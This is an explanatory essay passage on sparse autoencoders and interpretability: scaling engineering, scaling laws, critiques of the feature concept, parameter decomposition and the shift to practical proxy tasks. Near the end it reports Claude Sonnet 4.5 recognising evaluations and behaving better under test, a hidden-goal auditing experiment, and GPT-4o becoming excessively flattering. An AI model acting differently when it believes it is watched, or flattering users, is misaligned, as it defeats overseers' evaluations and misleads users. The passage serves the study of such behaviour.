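The June 2024 post on engineering, which was partly a job advertisement, made a slightly weaker claim than the October announcement. Anthropic now expected engineering to be "one of the major bottlenecks" and described research and engineering as inseparable. Its researchers built better infrastructure only after an idea showed promise, because many ideas fail.

The post's first example is shuffling the training data. While working on the one-layer paper, the team had 100 terabytes of it: 100 billion activations of about a kilobyte each, far more than the 8 billion used for the SAEs in the paper. The team originally chose a random order for the whole dataset and gave each job one share of the shuffled output to write. The activations for each share were scattered throughout the original data, so every job had to read all of it.

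If each job can hold 100 gigabytes (GB) in memory, shuffling a 100-terabyte (TB) dataset takes 1,000 jobs. Each job reads the whole dataset, so together they read 100 petabytes, a thousand times the dataset's size. At 1 GB per second, each job would spend about 28 hours reading. Anthropic's actual shuffles took hours at first and days later on.

The replacement, which the team adapted from a blog post, works in several passes:

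1. Each job loads a different 100 GB of the data, shuffles it and deals it into 100 files of 1 GB. The first file from every job goes into the first pile, the second into the second pile, and so on. There are now 100 piles of 1 TB, and each will become one hundredth of the final order.
2. The jobs do the same to each pile, which leaves 10,000 piles of 10 GB.
3. Every pile now fits in memory, so a job can load it, shuffle it and write it out in its final place.

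Each of the three passes reads the data once, for a total of 300 terabytes instead of 100 petabytes. If 1,000 jobs share the work at the same speed as before, each spends five minutes reading. Adding a fourth pass would be enough to handle 100 petabytes of data.

Anthropic acknowledged that none of this was new. The obstacle fits the engineering view, since a solution existed but still had to be built. SAEs may not need such a thorough shuffle, though. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a large public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. The team shuffled activations only within groups of about a million, enough for some 240 training steps. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would make little difference but didn't test this systematically. If they were right, a fairly small experiment might have spared other teams some difficult engineering.

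### Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported the result anticipated in the October announcement. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer, so training took less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents, approximately |
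|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

All three dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. The largest was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the share of dead latents. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, in which 7 percent of latents were dead, soon gave this expectation some support.

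The team chose the dictionary size and the length of training using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller experiments that predict the results of larger ones. The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. The team tried many combinations of the two and found that the lowest loss at each level of compute followed an approximate power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by about the same proportion. As compute grew, it was best to increase the number of latents slightly faster than the number of steps. Developers had long planned the training of language models this way, so it now seemed that a laboratory could budget for an SAE in advance.

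The latents were also much more abstract than those in the one-layer model. The most famous one responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, it was the most active latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

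Another latent responds to errors in code. It came on when a Python function used the misspelled variable name "rihgt", and did the same for similar mistakes in C and Scheme, two other programming languages. It stayed off when the same misspelling appeared in an English sentence about directions, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. Steering produced effects in both directions:

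- With the latent held at three times its maximum, Claude was given correct code and produced an error message for it.
- With the latent held at minus five times its maximum, Claude was given faulty code and produced the output that the corrected code would have given.
- When the researchers also added a prompt for a new line of code, Claude rewrote the function without the mistake, though this depended on the exact wording of the input.

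A third latent tracked addition. It responded to the name of a function that added two numbers, but not when the function multiplied them. It also responded to a function that only called another function to add them. When the researchers forced the latent on while Claude worked out what a multiplication function would return for 1 and 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum.

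These experiments showed that SAEs could find something intelligible in a large commercial model, which was still an open question in October 2023. They are weaker evidence about typical latents. Templeton and colleagues chose most of their detailed examples because they were easy to interpret, and used steering values far outside the normal range. Pushing a direction to ten times its maximum shows that it can make a model talk about a bridge, but not how much the model relies on it in ordinary use. A comparison of 100 random latents with 100 random neurons is better evidence about typical latents. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote and tested the labels, and the latents were significantly more interpretable on average. The latents also weren't just copies of neurons. For 82 percent of a random sample of latents, the most similar neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

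### Making millions of latents visible

Researchers still have to inspect the latents, and the second engineering example in Anthropic's post is the system that prepares the pages they use. Each page shows the passages on which a latent was most active, a random selection of weaker examples, and the latent's value on every token around them. The source text has 100 million tokens, so a complete table of values for one million latents would have 100 trillion entries. The system has to find the useful entries without storing the whole table.

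It first divides the text into parts and the latents into groups, and each job takes one of each. For each latent, the job keeps the *K* tokens with the highest values and 10*K* random tokens on which the latent was active. A second set of jobs merges these lists, so each latent has its strongest examples from the entire text.

The surrounding tokens are harder because the chosen examples for any group of latents are scattered across all 100 million tokens. In the first version, a job could not easily read only the activations it needed. The engineers added a step in which each job goes through one part of the text and copies the activations each group of latents needs into a separate file for that group. Each final job then opens its group's files, calculates the missing values and writes the page.

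This is ordinary data engineering, like the shuffle, but the research depends on it. A person made the base64 discovery by reading examples and noticing something odd. With 34 million latents, nobody can read most of the pages, and Templeton and colleagues listed the number of latents as a problem that would remain even if SAEs worked perfectly.

### Too large for one processor

OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 shows why a large SAE needs many processors. OpenAI hasn't published the width of GPT-4's residual stream, so this example assumes 4,096 numbers per token. The encoder and decoder then each need 16 million × 4,096 weights, or about 131 billion in total. At four bytes each, the weights take up 524 GB. Training also stores a gradient for each weight, which is used to adjust it, and Adam, the training algorithm that Gao and colleagues used, stores two running averages per weight.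 The total is about 2.1 TB, while a typical data-centre graphics processor at the time had 80 GB of memory.

The latents take up more space. Gao and colleagues processed 131,072 tokens per step in most of their experiments. At that batch size, 16 million latents would produce about two trillion values per step, and the TopK rule would then set nearly all of them to zero.

Engineers often divide a deep language model by giving each processor a few of its layers, but an SAE has too few layers for this, only an encoder and a decoder. Gao and colleagues instead divided their SAE into 512 parts with about 32,000 latents each. The *k* highest readings on a token could be in any of the parts, so the processors have to exchange their highest readings before the TopK rule can select which latents to keep. Gao and colleagues also wrote special routines that skip most of the multiplications involving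 inactive latents, which in theory could make training up to six times as fast. At the largest scales, a simple implementation could be ten times slower than theirs.

Their scaling laws covered both the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents. For SAEs on GPT-4 with 32 active latents per token, their formula comes to approximately

error = 1.49 × *n*^(−0.163) + 0.20

where *n* is the number of latents and the error is the share of variance that a fully trained SAE fails to explain. With one million latents the error is about 36 percent, and with 16 million it is about 30 percent. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but halving it takes about 70 times as many latents. Going from 16 million to roughly 1.2 billion would therefore reduce the error from 30 percent to 25.

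The second term doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. According to the formula, an SAE with 32 active latents would still miss a fifth of the variance however many latents it had to choose from. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected this floor on the error. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise that an SAE can't compress. Allowing more active latents lowers the floor, but it also makes each token harder to interpret.

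The compute needed to train an SAE grows faster than its number of latents. For SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed before the error stopped improving grew as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of latents. Doubling the latents therefore required about 1.6 times as much data and, with twice as many latents to train, about 3.1 times as much compute. They didn't have enough compute to train their largest SAE until its error stopped improving. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error less.

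Still, the larger dictionaries were better in ways that matter more than reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues collected 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, and measured how well the best single latent performed on each. In tests on GPT-2, adding latents generally improved the scores and made the effects of removing a latent more concentrated on a few output tokens. These results are the study's best evidence for the engineering view, because training didn't reward either one. But when the researchers looked at random examples, many of the GPT-4 latents responded to a mixture of things. They thought better methods and greater scale might fix this.

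### Every layer at once

An SAE at one layer can reveal a step in a model's reasoning without showing where the step came from. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and asked how John feels. The two latents that did most to favour "sad" over "happy" represented wanting to be alone and sadness. The model seems to have inferred the sadness from the wish, but tracing that inference would require latents at other layers too.

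Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and at selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. They trained three at each of these layers, one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The main collection contained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Training it took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020. The team saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations to disk, more than 200 times the amount in Anthropic's shuffling example.

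The team needed this much storage because it used the same activations many times. Eight billion activations from one location in the 9-billion-parameter model filled about 100 tebibytes. Without stored activations, the team would have had to run the language model again for every new SAE. It calculated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating it once.

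Reading the data back fast enough was also a problem. An SAE training step is so short that the processors can finish one batch before the next arrives from disk. Training a single SAE on the 9-billion-parameter model without delays required reading more than one gibibyte per second, and the team often trained several SAEs with different levels of sparsity on the same activations. They therefore set up servers that read each batch once and held it in memory for all the training jobs that needed it. Because the jobs ran at different speeds, the SAEs didn't all see the same data in the same order, which the team accepted in exchange for faster training.

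Google DeepMind (2025) announced the successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December. It includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that dictionaries spanning several layers were the hardest part to train. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder has a decoder direction for its own layer and every later one, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of decoder weights.

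Routines like OpenAI's, which skip inactive latents, kept the amount of calculation roughly proportional to the number of layers. The team still had to store all the weights, so it spread them over many processors. To save training time, it built the multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones. At first this produced many duplicate latents, because SAEs at different layers had learned nearly the same concept. To avoid this, the team started with the earliest layer and, after choosing each latent, excluded its closest matches in later layers. Even with these methods, Gemma Scope 2 has full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

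Anthropic's circuit-tracing work of 2025 was a feat of scale for the same reason. It used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, described earlier, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. McDougall and colleagues credit it with showing the value of studying how latents in different layers interact. They built their own collection partly so that others could use the approach to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and cases where a model's written reasoning doesn't match how it reached its answer. In two years, the field had gone from studying one layer with 512 neurons to tracing individual answers through a commercial model, and engineers deserve much of the credit.

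### What more latents are supposed to find

Templeton and colleagues reported that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but that their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of them. They also checked for hundreds of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that the more often a concept appeared in the training text, the more likely it was to have a latent. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

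This gives engineers a target size, because a concept that appears once in a billion tokens should need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. For one layer with activations of 4,096 numbers, that dictionary would have around 8 trillion weights. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature, and that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Claude took. They concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms, so even the team that had done the most to scale SAEs didn't think larger versions of the same method would be enough.

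Better algorithms would help only if there is a definite set of features to find. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that such a set exists and that an unlimited dictionary would recover it. On this view, a small dictionary represents the model's own features coarsely, and each larger one represents them more precisely. The missing boroughs would then be features that the SAE hasn't learned yet. The same explanation would apply to San Francisco, which had one latent in the smallest of the three Claude dictionaries, two in the next and eleven in the largest.

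But an SAE could also produce eleven latents because splitting the subject up reduces its loss, whether or not the model makes the same divisions. The scaling laws don't show which is happening, since they predict only how well an SAE will reconstruct activations and how few latents it will use. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they could study scientifically how to lower the loss without knowing whether the loss measured what they cared about.

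## The view that the basic concepts are still unsettled

Some researchers think the field needs clearer concepts more than larger experiments, because a lower loss doesn't prove that latents match anything in the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of this case. The review has 29 authors, including researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some insiders share these doubts.

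### What counts as a feature

SAEs are meant to find features, but Sharkey and colleagues found no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. Defining it as a concept that the model represents doesn't explain how to tell whether a model represents a given concept. Nobody has a rule for deciding whether Claude 3 Sonnet has one San Francisco feature or eleven, so nobody can say which of its three dictionaries came closest to the model's actual features.

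Research can make progress without a clear definition. The review acknowledges that confused concepts can be useful, and biologists studied genes for decades before learning that genes consist of DNA. But they could test their guesses by crossing plants and counting the offspring. SAEs, by contrast, are trained for sparsity, which is a poor proxy for interpretability, according to the review.

One reason is feature absorption. In the review's example, a latent for words that begin with E stays off on "elephant" because a separate elephant latent covers that word. The label "begins with E" therefore has a hidden exception, and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. The review suggests aiming for the shortest complete description instead of the sparsest one, though it acknowledges that no such substitute may be good enough.

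The errors in an SAE's copy of an activation raise a similar doubt. The review cites evidence that a linear formula can predict much of an error's size and direction from the original activation. This suggests that the errors aren't just noise that researchers can ignore, and that SAEs systematically miss some kinds of structure. That would fit OpenAI's scaling law, which includes some error that extra latents don't remove.

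The dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats have one, even though the language model can refuse in either case. This dependence casts doubt on researchers' hope that SAEs would find the model's fundamental units.

SAEs assume that a model represents concepts as vectors that add together, and that a longer vector means a stronger concept. Linear probes, steering and the SAEs themselves provide good evidence that some concepts work this way, but in some models, others do not.

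### Connections that do nothing

Even a perfect list of features would leave out how the weights compute one feature from another. A researcher at Goodfire complained that methods such as SAEs reveal "a lot about the structure of the dataset" and much less about the computation.

Transcoders provide weights between latents, but superposition makes these weights hard to interpret too. Suppose two successive layers both use the three arrows from the earlier examples, and the model only needs to pass each feature on unchanged. The connection from the first feature to its counterpart has a weight of 1. Because the arrows overlap, its connections to the other two have weights of −½. If the features never occur together, these negative connections have no effect, because ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros. But someone looking at the weights might think the first feature suppresses the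 others.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied "interference weights" in a one-layer transformer. These connections between latents are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had already found many possible examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where some connected latents were never active together in millions of tokens. Larger dictionaries don't remove this problem, because all the latents still interact through the same residual stream.

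### A paradigm and its anomalies

People often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it is too young to have shared theories and methods. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* compares the field to studying a microprocessor by damaging one part at a time, which would reveal little without a theory of how computers work. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that the field already has a paradigm, but one that is in trouble.

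The argument uses Thomas Kuhn's account of science. Researchers who share a paradigm spend most of their time solving puzzles within it. Some results don't fit, and if enough of these anomalies accumulate, researchers start to question their basic assumptions and may adopt a new paradigm.

In Sharkey's account, interpretability inherited its paradigm from neuroscience. Looking for the inputs that most strongly activate a latent resembles what Hubel and Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959, and ablation resembles cooling or burning part of a brain. The first wave of work, from about 2012 to 2021, focused on neurons and ran into polysemanticity, which neuroscientists had known about for years. SAEs began a second wave, whose anomalies include the problems above, features that need several dimensions, and mixed results on practical tasks. Sharkey thought a crisis had begun by 2025.

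Sharkey admits that whether this counts as a crisis is a matter of judgement, and someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning might describe its history differently. The list of anomalies is still useful because any replacement would have to explain them. Researchers have fixes for several, including Matryoshka SAEs for feature splitting and cross-layer transcoders for features spread over layers, but these don't provide one consistent account of what a feature is. Sharkey's own candidate, parameter decomposition, redefines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, so it still needs a definition of a mechanism.

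### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition assumes that a model uses only some of its machinery on each token. If part of the weights stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing that part while the model reads about tax law shouldn't change the output. The method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the dot product of the incoming activation with its direction v, and adds that multiple of its direction u to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition. A separate matrix holds the remainder, so the total equals the original weights.

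The earliest version was too expensive for all but very small networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper and recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied a new version, called VPD, to a complete language model. It trains the pieces as follows:

1. A second network looks at the model's activations and gives every piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 on each token.
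2. Training multiplies each piece by a number *m* between *g* and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay intact, while a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full.
3. The model's output has to stay close to the original whatever the values of *m*. Training tries random values, and also uses an adversary, an algorithm that searches for the values that do the most damage.
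4. Penalties keep the importances low and discourage pieces that matter on many tokens.

The three arrows show why the third step matters. Suppose that a layer copies its input unchanged, and the input is always d₁, d₂ or d₃. Two pieces can do this, one for the horizontal coordinate and one for the vertical. But a sparsity penalty favours three pieces, one for each arrow, because then only one has to be important at a time. On d₁, the d₁ piece alone gives the correct output, (1, 0). If the adversary also turns on the d₂ piece, that piece adds −½ × d₂, because the component of d₁ along d₂ is −½. The output becomes (1.25, −0.433). The three-piece solution therefore fails, which pushes training away from this kind of splitting.

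Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were in use, and 205 were important on an average token. They then repeated the training with between half and four times as many pieces available. The number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of latents in use in transcoders rose almost in proportion to dictionary size. This is the best evidence for the method because it bears directly on whether a decomposition has a natural stopping point.

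VPD also works on attention, which SAEs and transcoders have handled badly. Several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, attended to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behavior to one pair of pieces spread across the heads. When they removed the pair's interaction, the heads stopped attending to recent tokens.

The copy is less impressive. With every piece at full strength, it predicted text as well as the original had after 82 percent of its training. With only the important pieces, the figure was between 8 and 12 percent. The adversary could also do much more harm when it had longer to search, even though it could weaken only pieces the method had marked as less than fully important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance to such attacks is enough. They also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is, so their penalties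 are stand-ins, much as sparsity is for SAEs.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing the direction that one piece writes so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only ten examples caused less disturbance than the hand edit near the emoticons and more elsewhere. The researchers had chosen an easy case, so this shows only that the pieces can guide an edit.

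### Does it work on larger models?

In a post announcing the paper, also titled *Interpreting language model parameters*, the team described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models. They then gave a language model five examples, four from one piece of the matrix and one from another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

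| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

The developers of a rival method ran this comparison, and they applied VPD to single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had used it on a whole model. Still, near-chance scores on the two larger models make "ready" look premature.

The rival method, from Cao and colleagues, uses SAEs again. They train a sparse encoder on the residual stream, and each of the encoder's latents switches one piece of the weight matrix on or off. They train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces linked to a chosen feature concentrated the effect on that feature 6.7 times as well as removing random pieces did. For VPD, the figure was 0.9. They also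 decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small together.

But their method doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights or to survive removal in any combination. They tested both requirements and found mixed or negative effects. Sharkey had hoped the first requirement would limit splitting, and Bushnaq and colleagues credit the second with preventing it. The version that works on larger models therefore leaves open the question about SAEs that parameter decomposition was meant to answer.

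### Concepts with a shape

Other researchers at Goodfire still study activations, but they doubt that every concept is a direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as a temperature, age, colour or day of the week. When they plotted the activations, the days formed a loop, and the colours formed a curved surface with hue running around it. When they moved activations gradually from the average position for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

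An SAE can represent such a loop in several ways. For example, the seven days could be evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0).

- A few latents can act as coordinates for the whole circle. The latent for the horizontal coordinate then has a value of about 0.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday, so it doesn't identify a day by itself.
- Each day can have its own latent. These are easy to label, but the labels don't show that the days form a cycle.

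In real models, Bhalla and colleagues mostly found something between the two, with overlapping latents that cover stretches of different sizes. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one latent fires at the cold end of the curve and another at the hot end. The label on each latent is accurate but doesn't describe temperature as a whole.

If this is right, a larger dictionary may divide the same curve into smaller stretches without finding anything new. Temperature would have no correct number of latents, just as a thermometer has no correct number of marks. This could also explain why separately trained SAEs often learn different latents, since many sets of stretches cover a curve equally well. Steering by adding a direction can also move a point off the curve. Adding (0, 1) to Monday's position at (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle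 and doesn't correspond to any day.

These explanations are plausible, but Bhalla and colleagues proposed them after others had found the problems. They also looked for curves mainly in concepts that vary continuously, so a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge may still be a direction. They describe their term for the shapes, "manifold", as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

Existing SAEs remain useful despite the curves. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents that fired together unusually often or unusually rarely, and the groups revealed both known shapes and new ones. They consider this method unreliable, because many latents respond to a mixture of things, but the best option until better tools exist. One candidate is Goodfire's block-sparse featurizer, which switches on several dimensions as a block. According to TechTalks' *Why Goodfire’s block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough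 in AI interpretability* (2026), an SAE divides the angles of a rotating line into separate ranges, while the new method gives the whole rotation one block and tracks the angle inside it.

Researchers at Anthropic have reached a similar conclusion. *The future of interpretability is geometric* quotes a paper in which they describe the many small pieces in a dictionary as "a kind of complexity tax". They expect descriptions of shapes to reduce this complexity where the shapes exist, and other tools to be necessary elsewhere.

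### Whether there are simple parts to find

All these proposals assume that a network has parts that people can understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject that assumption in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that isn't apparent from the separate parts. Similarly, meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

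They also see a conflict between detail and brevity. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model with the same behaviour. A short explanation must therefore omit the unusual cases, where dangerous failures often occur.

Hendrycks and Hiscott cite evidence from well before SAEs. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, that were involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts explained less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. It looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthens or suppresses them.

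The argument about brevity is weaker than it looks, because programmers maintain software with millions of lines by reading only the part they need. But that works only if the parts make sense separately, which is the point in dispute. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because even the largest SAEs leave out enough to badly damage a model's predictions.

The weather comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the one Hendrycks and Hiscott draw. Forecasters ignore molecules, but they rely on equations for how air moves and exchanges heat, and those equations are a causal theory at a larger scale. Representation engineering may work at a better scale than SAEs do, but it also usually involves finding directions in activations, so curved representations are a problem for it too.

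Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the search for causal theories. Potts argues that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still study, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Potts also rejects the objection that engineers need results and not understanding, since structural engineers need models of the wind, and argues that deep causal theories eventually lead to new techniques and products.

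Potts also argues that interpretability has produced useful results. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of examining an image classifier to design a better classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns, led to improvements in a different type of language model.

These examples show that studying a network's internals can produce useful results, but none of them involves an SAE. Complete access to a network makes experiments easier, but it doesn't guarantee a short explanation. Potts's argument is therefore a good reason to keep looking for theories, but only a weak reason to expect them to include the current concept of a feature.

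### What would count as progress

Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when knowing its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or achieve some other practical goal. Bushnaq and colleagues are stricter and want an explanation that someone could run as an algorithm, without the original model, and get essentially the same outputs. Their current diagrams show which pieces influence which others, but nobody can run them this way.

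The researchers studying curves want to find the shapes automatically and also to understand how the model computes with them. Goodfire has reported one example of such computation, a general-purpose addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would be satisfied if researchers could reliably make a model more honest or harder to attack by adjusting its representations, even without knowing the mechanism. They cite early successes with this approach and think it deserves more of the money now going to mechanistic work.

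Potts wants theories that improve models, and admits that interpretability has had no real safety success. The essay's example is from 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals helped. Potts would have been convinced that interpretability could contribute to safety if such analysis had played a meaningful part.

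Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards this kind of test. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components. The team now gives more weight to describing models at other levels of abstraction, and to work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

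## The view that practical tasks should decide

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, several of whose members worked on the Gemma Scope collections, had made a similar change a year before Anthropic did. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that the team had once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Progress, including their own, had disappointed them. They would now choose problems that matter for AI safety and judge a method by whether it helps solve them.

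### Casper's scorecard

Stephen Casper had argued for much the same standard in May 2024, in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence post mentioned at the start. Early that month, Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do and gave each a probability. When the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet came out, Casper judged that it had done three of the ten.

Casper also scored the paper. For each prediction with probability *p*, the paper gained 1 − *p* if it had done the predicted thing and lost *p* if it hadn't, for a total of −0.74. The total equals the number of things done minus the sum of the probabilities, so Casper had expected about 3.74 and got 3, a small shortfall for so harsh a verdict. Casper praised the experiments but wondered whether "safety washing", or presenting research as safety work to win approval, explained Anthropic's agenda better than practical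 safety did.

Two of the predictions show what Casper wanted. One was that the paper would demonstrate a useful type of task, and Casper gave it credit for finding latents related to safety. The other was that it would find and remove a harmful behaviour at least as well as other methods could, and Casper gave it no credit for that.

One reader asked whether the steering experiments already counted as a practical task. Casper objected that Anthropic's researchers had looked through the dictionary for interesting latents and then shown what those latents could do, whereas a fair test would start from a list of edits chosen beforehand. He added that they hadn't tried making the same changes with other methods, such as fine-tuning. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE needs a great deal of compute before anyone can make the first edit.

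Another reader pointed out that outsiders could run many of the missing comparisons, but only a large company could test whether SAEs worked on a large model. This is a good defence of Anthropic's choice of experiment, but it doesn't address Casper's main complaint, since a method can work on a large model and still be worse than the alternatives.

### Proxy tasks

The DeepMind team came to a similar conclusion from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping that they would provide an interpretable description of any activation. Its new designs produced more accurate copies of activations with the same number of active latents. But Nanda and colleagues write that in the six months after Anthropic's one-layer paper they learned little about whether that hope was justified. They knew that a perfect copy would be excellent but that they wouldn't get one, and they couldn't tell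 what a somewhat smaller error meant or how small it had to be.

The team learned much more once they applied SAEs to specific tasks, and the mostly poor results led them to cut back their SAE research. They still consider SAEs powerful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a dataset of examples instead.

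The team's general remedy is the proxy task, an objective task that researchers can attempt on today's models and that tracks progress towards a larger goal, which the team calls a North Star. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to that goal. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error is a poor proxy task by that test.

The main example concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Nanda and colleagues get to the proxy task in three steps:

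1. The broad aim is to find out how well aligned future models are, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend.
2. Models that recognise a test may behave better during it, so the North Star is to stop them acting differently when tested.
3. The proxy task is to suppress evaluation awareness in a current model.

Anthropic faced this problem in 2025 while auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction for evaluation awareness and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran, which is steering with a negative multiple. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8 percent.

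That figure may not match the rate in ordinary use. The direction might also carry some information about misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause bad actions instead of uncovering them. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but say researchers have to check for it. They also ask whether the direction represents awareness of tests or of fictional scenarios in general. Despite these doubts, the experiment gave Anthropic good reason not to trust the score of zero.

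The Sonnet audit was also a test of SAEs. When the DeepMind team was working on SAEs in 2024, it would have expected them to help steer a model away from something as abstract as evaluation awareness, but in the audit they did no better than ordinary steering.

A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one experiment that the team praises, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to discover it. But the colleagues had the training data, which included a small share of obviously suspicious documents, so a clever text search could find the answer. The task can be even simpler, such as predicting what changing a particular part of the model will do. The standard is therefore less narrow than it sounds, since a theory about a model's internals can meet it if researchers use the theory to make a surprising prediction that turns out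 to be right.

### The simplest method first

Nanda and colleagues also advise researchers to pick problems by comparative advantage, meaning the problems where their particular skills add most. The team thinks interpretability researchers are good at discovering unexpected things and at providing evidence that doesn't depend on the text a model produces. It also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first, even on problems that researchers picked because they expected to need elaborate methods.

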